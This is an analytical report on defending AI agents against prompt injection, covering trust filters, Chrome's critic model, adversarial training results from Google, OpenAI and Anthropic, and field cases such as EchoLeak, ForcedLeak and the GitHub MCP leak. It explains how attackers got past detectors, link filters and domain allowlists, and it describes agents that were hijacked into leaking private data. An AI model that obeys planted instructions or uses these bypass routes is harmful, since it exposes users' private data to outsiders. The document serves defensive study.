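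The levels depend on who wrote the content and whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by "approved" content from owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors, then content from people with no history in the project. According to GitHub's reference page, workflows in public repositories require the approved level unless the maintainer chooses another. Private repositories have no automatic minimum.

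The default setting would keep the stranger's bug report from reaching the agent, along with honest reports from other strangers. A maintainer can let individual reports through by adding an approval label, but a person has to look at each one first. GitHub suggests a lower minimum for agents that sort community reports, which admits contributors' issues but still excludes people with no history. The filter therefore gives little protection to a workflow that has to read everyone's reports.

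Unlike a detector, the filter doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. But it relies on account identity, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that the gateway labels as approved.

GitHub's two labeling systems also disagree about some content:

| Content | Label from the MCP server | Level in Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| File in the main branch of a public repository | Untrusted | Merged, the highest level |
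| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Approved |

The MCP server treats files in public repositories as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them through pull requests, while Agentic Workflows trusts the same files because a maintainer accepted them. Both positions are defensible. Microsoft's account of the MCP server describes a third policy, under which issues from private repositories are trusted. Because these definitions differ, a company has to read the labeling code to learn what its agent treats as untrusted.

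Agentic Workflows also tracks which data is secret but doesn't yet enforce any rule based on it. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter therefore can't prevent leaks between repositories. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration of such a leak that Noma Security disclosed on July 6, 2026. In GitLost, a public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. A secrecy rule like the one in Copilot CLI's experimental mode is designed to block the public comment, even when the attacker's text has reached the agent.

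### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome's agent, a planning model reads web pages and chooses the next action, such as clicking a button, so text planted on a page can mislead it. In December 2025, Parker introduced a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before the browser carries it out. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated rejections, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

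Parker names both CaMeL and Willison's dual-model pattern as partial inspirations. Chrome keeps their separation between the model that reads untrusted text and a trusted component that doesn't, but divides the work differently:

| | CaMeL | Chrome's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the actions | A model that never reads untrusted text | A model that reads web pages |
| When it chooses them | Before the program reads any outside data | As it goes from page to page |
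| What checks them | An interpreter with fixed policies | A second model |
| What the check uses | The plan and the source of each value | The user's goal and metadata about the action |

In Chrome, unlike in CaMeL, planted text can lead the planner to propose a new step, and the protection depends on the critic rejecting that step. The critic is a language model and can make mistakes, so Chrome doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee about control flow.

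In return, Chrome's agent can respond to what it finds, which CaMeL couldn't do on AgentDyn. Many steps in web browsing only become clear during the task, and an agent that failed whenever a site showed an unexpected page would be of little use. This is probably why Google didn't adopt all of CaMeL's design.

The critic's isolation also has limits. Parker claims only that the web can't poison it "directly". The metadata describes an action chosen by a planner that has read the page, so a hijacked planner might pass the attacker's words to the critic. How easily this could happen depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify.

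Isolation also leaves the critic with less information. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic can easily reject a visit to the user's bank. But if the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, the critic can't read the page to check whether an action is on the list or who put it there. Ma and colleagues found agents easiest to hijack on requests like this.

### Agent Origin Sets

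Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. Browsers already separate sites by origin, which is roughly a site's address, so that one site can't read another's data. An agent that moves between sites while the user is logged in could undo this protection. In Google's full design, a gating function that receives no web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent can read from both sets but can click and type only on sites in the second.

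Suppose the user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a supermarket cart. The recipe site can be read-only and the supermarket site writable. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's email and copy a message, the gating function has to approve the email site first. Chrome can also hide embedded content, such as an advertisement, if its origin isn't in either set.

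This is a coarse form of information-flow control, since data from the permitted sites can go only to the writable ones. But Chrome tracks sites, not individual pieces of data, so within a task it doesn't distinguish a private message from a public notice on the same site. Webmail is difficult to protect this way because a stranger's email, the user's private messages and the button that sends a reply all belong to one origin. An attack that stays inside the mailbox doesn't cross any boundary that the sets protect.

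The browser can enforce the sets deterministically with ordinary code, but a model helps decide which origins belong in them. When the planner tries to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether it is relevant, so the decision to leave an origin out is not deterministic.

Google first built a version that tracked only the writable set. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the critic and the restriction to relevant origins as protections for Chrome's auto browse feature, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. Google's description from August 2026 therefore doesn't establish that the full design has replaced the first version. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how many attacks the critic or the origin limits stop, or how often they block legitimate actions.

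### Sophos's claim about mainstream agent tools

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that designs such as CaMeL and the dual-model pattern are promising but that no mainstream agent tool has adopted them, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. McKerchar also says that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists.

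| Software | What it has in common with these designs | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | Labels, fixed checks and a quarantined model | Stable status; it is also a toolkit, not a finished agent |
| Copilot CLI | Labels and fixed checks | Activation by default, and rules for most tools |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A fixed trust filter, on by default in public repositories | Enforcement of secrecy rules |
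| Chrome's agent | A checker isolated from web content, and limits on sites | An interpreter or policy engine that decides on each action |

None of the four contradicts McKerchar's claim about CaMeL, because none runs CaMeL's interpreter. The broader claim is harder to defend, because McKerchar describes the family as structural fixes that use process boundaries and policy engines, and the filter in Agentic Workflows fits that description. Copilot CLI also contains a working form of information-flow control, although users have to know about a hidden setting to turn it on. The claim is more accurate if "adopted" means that a general coding agent tracks both trust and secrecy by default.

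These cases don't test the claim for Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes or Gemini CLI. McKerchar's statement is the only evidence considered here for those tools. The article doesn't list OpenAI's Codex among the tools that lack these designs, so it doesn't establish whether Codex uses them.

### Why a sandbox doesn't replace information-flow control

Many agent tools offer sandboxing, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach. McKerchar notes that it is often off by default. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, uses controls in the operating system's kernel, but users have to turn it on with a command. GitHub (2026) has since given company administrators central control over Copilot's sandbox in JetBrains code editors, as a public preview. Administrators can set file and network access for all users, who can't override those settings.

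A typical sandbox might not stop the bug-report attack. The agent needs to read the project folder, which contains .env, and it needs to reach GitHub to post comments. If the sandbox allows both, the agent can read the secrets and publish them without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. An administrator could block .env, but would have to do the same for every other file that might contain something private. Information-flow control can allow the agent to read .env and to post comments, but stop it from posting after it has read the file.

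Information-flow control can miss data sent by a script that opens its own network connection if the policy engine checks only tool calls. A network firewall can block that connection even if an attacker has taken over the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a layer in Agentic Workflows, which runs the agent inside a virtual machine and containers and limits its connections to a list of permitted addresses. These limits are meant to hold even when a compromised component runs arbitrary code. But the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job, and filtering by address can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a password.

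## How developers test and harden the agents they ship

Detectors, trained models and model-based checks such as Chrome's critic make mistakes, so companies that ship agents attack their own products to find those mistakes before attackers do, a practice called red teaming. The developer searches for injections that succeed, trains the model on them or adds a rule, and tests the new version with new attacks, since the model may have learned only to recognize the old ones. After the release, the developer watches for attacks on real users and uses them in the next round of training and testing.

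### How Google hardened Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind's May 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes one full round of this loop. It covers Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which are now several generations old, but few developers have published as much detail.

In each test, the conversation contained private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. An attack succeeded only if the model called a tool that sent the correct information to the attacker. The attacker didn't know this information or the earlier conversation, so the same text had to work across many conversations. The team scored each text on 500 conversations that the attacker hadn't practiced on.

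The team used three automated attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the target more likely to comply. The third was a version of TAP, the attack Hofer and colleagues later tested. In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks produced an injection that worked in over 70% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

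The team then added eight simple defenses, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. The static test reused texts developed against the undefended model, while the adaptive test ran the search again with the defense in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. In the other eight, the old texts worked better, probably because the defense gave the search confusing feedback without making the model much safer. A developer who runs only adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses that static attacks would reveal.

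One of the most effective defenses was to follow the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. This limited the adaptive TAP attack to a 10.8% success rate in the calendar scenario. But the warning could also stop an agent from giving an airline the user's passport number when the user wants it to.

For Gemini 2.5, the team switched from adding defenses to training the model itself to ignore injections. It collected successful attacks, had a model rewrite them into many thousands more, and paired each with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. It then trained Gemini on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results test whether the resistance extends to a tool that wasn't in the training data.

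| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google's reported average reduction of about 47% is in percentage points, as the mean of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Much of that drop came from Beam Search, whose strings of random tokens almost stopped working. For the two attacks that write ordinary language, the mean fell only from 91% to 62%. Those attacks are closer to the plausible stories that OpenAI finds most effective in the real world.

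Gemini 2.5 had looked much more robust in a static test. The team collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, with tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had relied on this test alone.

Combining the trained model with the warning cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had cut it to 10.8% on the older model, so most of the protection in this scenario seems to come from one sentence in the prompt. The team suspects that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in its simple tests, where the attacker needs just one extra tool call.

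The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in other ways. Google thinks the newer model's greater capability may even have helped attacks written in ordinary language succeed. The team also trained and tested the model with the same three attack methods, so the results don't measure how well it would resist other methods.

How well Google's newer models resist attacks still depends on the attacker. Recent Gemini models resist nearly all old contest attacks, but in tests by Kurakin and colleagues, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon could still hijack a copy of the same model. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes improvements over earlier models but gives no absolute attack success rates.

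### OpenAI's automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times before settling on an attack.

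OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it has an advantage over real attackers. It found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. One attack it found was the email that led the agent to send a resignation letter.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users. The update is a documented case of adversarial training in a named product, but OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after it, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

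In the same post, OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) also says that no model is completely immune, and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The latter advice fits Ma and colleagues' finding that vague requests are easier to hijack.

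### One attempt or a hundred

If attackers can't be stopped completely, the number of attempts they get becomes important. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an agent resists 99% of attempts, *p* is 1%, and an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one email, 9.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. A company could accurately report that its agent resists 99% of attacks even though a persistent attacker would probably get through.

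Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5.1, includes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attack attempts at each. With an added detector running, 0.39% of all attempts on another model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but did so in only 11.

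An attack success rate averaged over all attempts can hide a serious weakness. A rate of 1% over 100 scenarios might mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable, or that one fails every time. A developer deciding which tools to give an agent needs to know which is the case.

### What the system cards measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both published system cards with prompt injection results in September 2026. The tests differ too much for their headline numbers to be compared directly. Several involve Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests and builds automated attackers. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

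| Test | Attacks | Attempts | Injection safeguards | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: contest benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks | Rates after 1, 10 and 15 | Off | Gray Swan |
| Anthropic: coding | Trained attacking model | 200 per scenario | Off and on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan |
| Anthropic: computer use | Trained attacking model | 200 per scenario | Off and on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan |
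| Anthropic: browser use | Fixed attacks found on an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | Off and on | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: GPT-Red | Automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | OpenAI |

The contest benchmark comes closest to a comparison between companies. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

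Those gaps are large, but the conditions weren't identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests switched on, and Anthropic doesn't know what safeguards the other companies' models had. The test also used a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model make that model look worse than the others.

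The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's main result, from tests with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which cuts failures from about one in 27 queries to one in 480. If those failures were spread evenly, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports how jailbreak resistance changes as the attacker makes more attempts, but it presents the injection result as an average per query.

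OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, which raises the same problem as in the Gemini tests. In OpenAI's tests with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker it had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar split for the injection result. It has dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

Results for direct attacks are a poor guide to how well agents resist attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct GPT-Red attacks but failed more often when the attacks came through tools and outside content.

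### How a stronger attacker changed Anthropic's results

Anthropic's coding test shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained its attacking model, Shade, on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended reasoning turned on. "Probes" are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

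| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate under the earlier attacker and the highest under the stronger one. The probes stopped most attacks on three of the four models, but given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

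Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers usually can't train on the exact scenario, and repeated attempts may expose them. The test also leaves out a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, which is part of the "auto mode" that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now uses by default. The rates with probes alone may therefore overstate the risk in that product.

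The Fable 5.1 figures are also harder to interpret because a different model often answered. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the product passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. With the stronger attacker, it handled about 64%. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8.

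Fable 5.1 may not be immune, because the classifier sends requests that look like hacking to another model, and the attacks that did reach Fable 5.1 may have been a different set that was easier to resist. The combined rate matters more to users, who get whichever model the classifier selects. The safeguard against misuse by users seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

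The results for other kinds of work were much better. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, with or without probes. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. But Anthropic had found those browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. The test of auto mode was therefore static, and an attacker who practiced against it might do better.

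### Large collections of similar attacks

Developers also collect attacks from the public. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, participants wrote emails meant to hijack a simulated email assistant. More than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts. These give developers plenty of material for training and testing, but contestants often resubmit small variations of a text that nearly worked, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of the number of different techniques.

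A November 2026 study suggests that this matters for training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B. Across 560 practice tasks, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

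At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers think this is partly because the tools reuse a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can count as variety. Training on thousands of such attacks may therefore teach a model to resist only a few tricks.

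The evidence is thin. The two percentages are 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. That difference could be due to chance, although the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three setups. The collections came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The team had also picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained model. The results therefore don't show that training on more attacks makes an agent worse than no training.

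The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so that the agent doesn't give up when it sees something suspicious. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers with around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. With no attack present, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before training, a gain of three tasks if the test used all 97.

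### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't rerun most of these tests. They don't have GPT-Red, the trained Shade attacker or Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios, and OpenAI keeps its agents' full reasoning private. Without the attack texts, they also can't tell whether a low success rate reflects thousands of different attacks or a few that the attacker kept rewording.

Even simple mistakes are hard to detect from a published table. In earlier Anthropic system cards, some results labeled "without thinking" came from models that had been using extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan found the error in its own tests, and Anthropic corrected it in the September card.

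Developers disclose even less about the last step of the loop, watching for attacks after release. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products and feeds the attackers' techniques back into training. In its account of Atlas, it doesn't say how many attacks it has found, how many succeeded, or how long users were exposed before an update reached them.

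## Failures in the field and misapplied defenses

Developers' tests cover only the attacks they thought to try, and outside researchers have found others in products that customers were already using. Three cases from 2025 have enough public detail to establish which defenses were present: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, and an attack on agents connected to GitHub. All three were demonstrations by security researchers. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from searches of live websites, which find many planted instructions but rarely show whether any worked.

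### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files. Instructions in the email could then make Copilot put private data into its answer, in a form that made the employee's browser send it out.

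Copilot had several defenses against this attack, and *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got past each one. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the researchers had addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing a link or an image. A content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load images from, allowed only a list of trusted domains. However, one Microsoft service on that list would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through it.

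The link filter and the domain list were deterministic defenses, the kind Microsoft prefers, but an attacker can look for cases that such rules don't cover.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and that customers had nothing to install. According to the paper, Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These measures change a filter and a permission rather than the model.

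Microsoft told Aim Labs that the EchoLeak flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. This is fair in that it worked on a live product, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside the research.

Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that an email from outside the company directed the model to internal data. Information-flow control checks for this combination, and could have stopped the leak if it had also checked images in Copilot's answers.

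### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Many companies also use a Salesforce feature that turns public web form submissions into sales leads. The security company Noma found that a stranger could put instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent could gather other customers' details and send them out in an image URL.

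Willison notes in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce had a content security policy to prevent this. But one of the domains the policy allowed had expired. SecurityWeek points out that an attacker could have registered the domain and used it to receive the stolen records, which would have made the theft hard to notice. Noma set up a server to log incoming requests, and its final test showed that an attacker could retrieve customer data, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

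Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The fix didn't change the model, which Noma had also blamed because it couldn't tell legitimate data from malicious instructions. A stranger's form could therefore still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send data to an address that wasn't on the list.

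Administrators also have to maintain the new list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that they must add every outside domain their agents need, or the agents may stop working properly. Somebody will therefore notice a missing domain and fix it, but an expired domain that stays on the list causes no problem until an attacker buys it.

It is unclear whether anyone used ForcedLeak to steal data. The Register (2025) asked Salesforce whether attackers had abused the flaw, and the company declined to answer.

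### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server. The researchers created an account with one public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, where anyone can post, and asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories, and published what it found in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The leak included the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

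Anthropic had trained the model to behave safely, but the training didn't stop the attack. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. This could have stopped the attack, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. Invariant Labs also says that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack, but it doesn't name them or give detection rates. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that enforces rules on agents.

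GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server, because the server had worked as designed and every call used access the user had granted. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. That rule would have stopped this leak, but it wouldn't protect a public repository that contains its own secrets, as in the bug-report example, and it would block any task that involves two projects.

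In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a filter that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and access keys. The filter blocks a common way for credentials to leak, but it probably would have let the demonstration's data through, because salaries and moving plans are not credentials. The optional FIDES labels in GitHub Copilot CLI come closer to fixing the problem because they are based on where the data came from.

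### How companies and users misapply defenses

Relying on a detector alone is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make. In Copilot, the detector was the main barrier between an outsider's email and the model, and the researchers got past it by rewording their instructions. Ravia attributes part of the weakness to a shortage of realistic injections to train detectors on. Microsoft had further barriers behind its detector, but a company that builds its own agent on Azure, turns on Prompt Shields and puts no limits on outgoing data has only the detector.

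Lists of trusted domains fail when nobody checks them after they are written. ForcedLeak depended on an entry that had been safe until the domain expired. EchoLeak shows that a domain still controlled by its rightful owner can also be dangerous if one of its services forwards data to others. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to check who controls each domain and what its services can do.

Broad permissions contributed most to the damage in the GitHub case. The user wanted a summary of issues in a public repository, which required no private access. But connecting an agent once with access to everything is more convenient than choosing repositories for each task. Such an agent passes every permission check while it leaks data, because the checks cover what the user is allowed to do rather than what the task requires.

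Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announces that standard Agentforce actions will require confirmation more often, to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and recommends that customers require it before sensitive actions they have added. The recommendation is sensible, though more prompts could worsen the confirmation fatigue that Costa and colleagues warn about. Approval prompts also can't stop attacks that involve no action to approve. In EchoLeak, the browser loaded an image automatically, so there was no step at which Copilot would have asked for confirmation.

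Some mistakes come from using a defense in conditions its developers didn't test. Reddy and Gujral suggest that putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything between them could have blocked EchoLeak. They cite the Spotlighting paper in support, but in it Hines and colleagues advise against simple delimiters and test only a keyword attack. EchoLeak's email, by contrast, read like normal office correspondence. The paper is therefore weak evidence that tags would have blocked EchoLeak, though they might have helped.

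A repair can also be too narrow to prevent the next leak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an incident monitor entry, reports new leaks from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, despite patches and safety mechanisms. The leaks occurred in April 2026, seven months after Salesforce began to enforce its list of trusted addresses.

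### Injections on live websites

Several teams have searched the web for injections they had not planted themselves. They used different methods, and only one team published enough to calculate how common the injections are.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The search found 27,860 matches. A review, done partly by hand and partly in groups of similar cases, confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. The rest were harmless text, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so more than half of what a keyword filter blocked would have been harmless if it had blocked every match.

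The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Most weren't attempts to steal anything. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, often to confuse or identify AI programs that collect their content. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in visitors' comments. These most resemble the bug-report attack, in which a stranger writes on somebody else's page.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well the injections work, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized affected pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model recognize hidden or unrelated text, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarizing a page is a mild test, though, since the models had no email account or payment tool for an attacker to misuse.

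Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of several Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. Google matched known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, notes meant to improve summaries, and a smaller number of malicious texts that tried to steal data or delete files. Malicious texts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 cases or from 2,500 to 3,300.

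Most of the malicious texts were unsophisticated, and some looked like experiments by the sites' owners. Google saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper.

The security company Palo Alto Networks found more determined attackers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published by its Unit 42 research team in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden instructions for AI systems that review ads. The page included 24 separate attempts to get the ad approved, with the text hidden in different ways. Other sites tried to make agents buy running shoes, send $5,000 to a stranger's account, or delete a database.

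Unit 42 concludes that criminals are actively using prompt injection, and the scam page supports this. But the team knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad-review system in actual use. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the intentions it recorded and attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5%, but without totals these percentages don't show how common either kind is. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from another security vendor, analyzes 10 injections found with a few trigger phrases, which shows that such injections exist but not how many there are.

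Searches by phrase have a more basic limit, since they find only attacks that use the expected wording. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI and read like a message to a colleague, so a search for "ignore previous instructions" would have missed it. These studies mostly count attacks that a simple detector could catch. They also cover only public pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and it can't include private emails, shared documents or customer forms, where the Copilot and Salesforce attacks arrived. The true number of planted injections is therefore higher than these counts, by an unknown amount.

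### Why many failures stay out of sight

Security teams usually track software flaws through CVE, a public list that gives each known flaw a number. The list works well for software that customers install, because they need to know which version to replace. Agents such as Copilot run on the provider's servers, and the provider can repair them without telling anyone. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, has a tag for services available only in hosted form. ForcedLeak was a similar leak, but The Register reported that it didn't require a CVE. A count of CVE entries could therefore include EchoLeak and miss ForcedLeak.

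| Flaw | Made public | CVE entry | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP attack | May 2025 | No faulty server version to list | Researchers' demonstration |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Not required | Salesforce declined to say |
| Copilot data leak | October 2025 | CVE-2025-59252 | None, according to Microsoft |
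| Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak | March 2026 | CVE-2026-26133 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak | June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | None, according to Microsoft |

Even a published entry may reveal little. Microsoft's June 2026 entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes the flaw in one sentence. It states that Microsoft has already fixed the problem, that users need to do nothing, and that Microsoft published the entry for transparency. It doesn't identify which defense failed or what change fixed the flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) have equally brief summaries, copied from Microsoft's two earlier entries. Public information about EchoLeak would be similarly limited without the detailed accounts by Aim Labs and by Reddy and Gujral.

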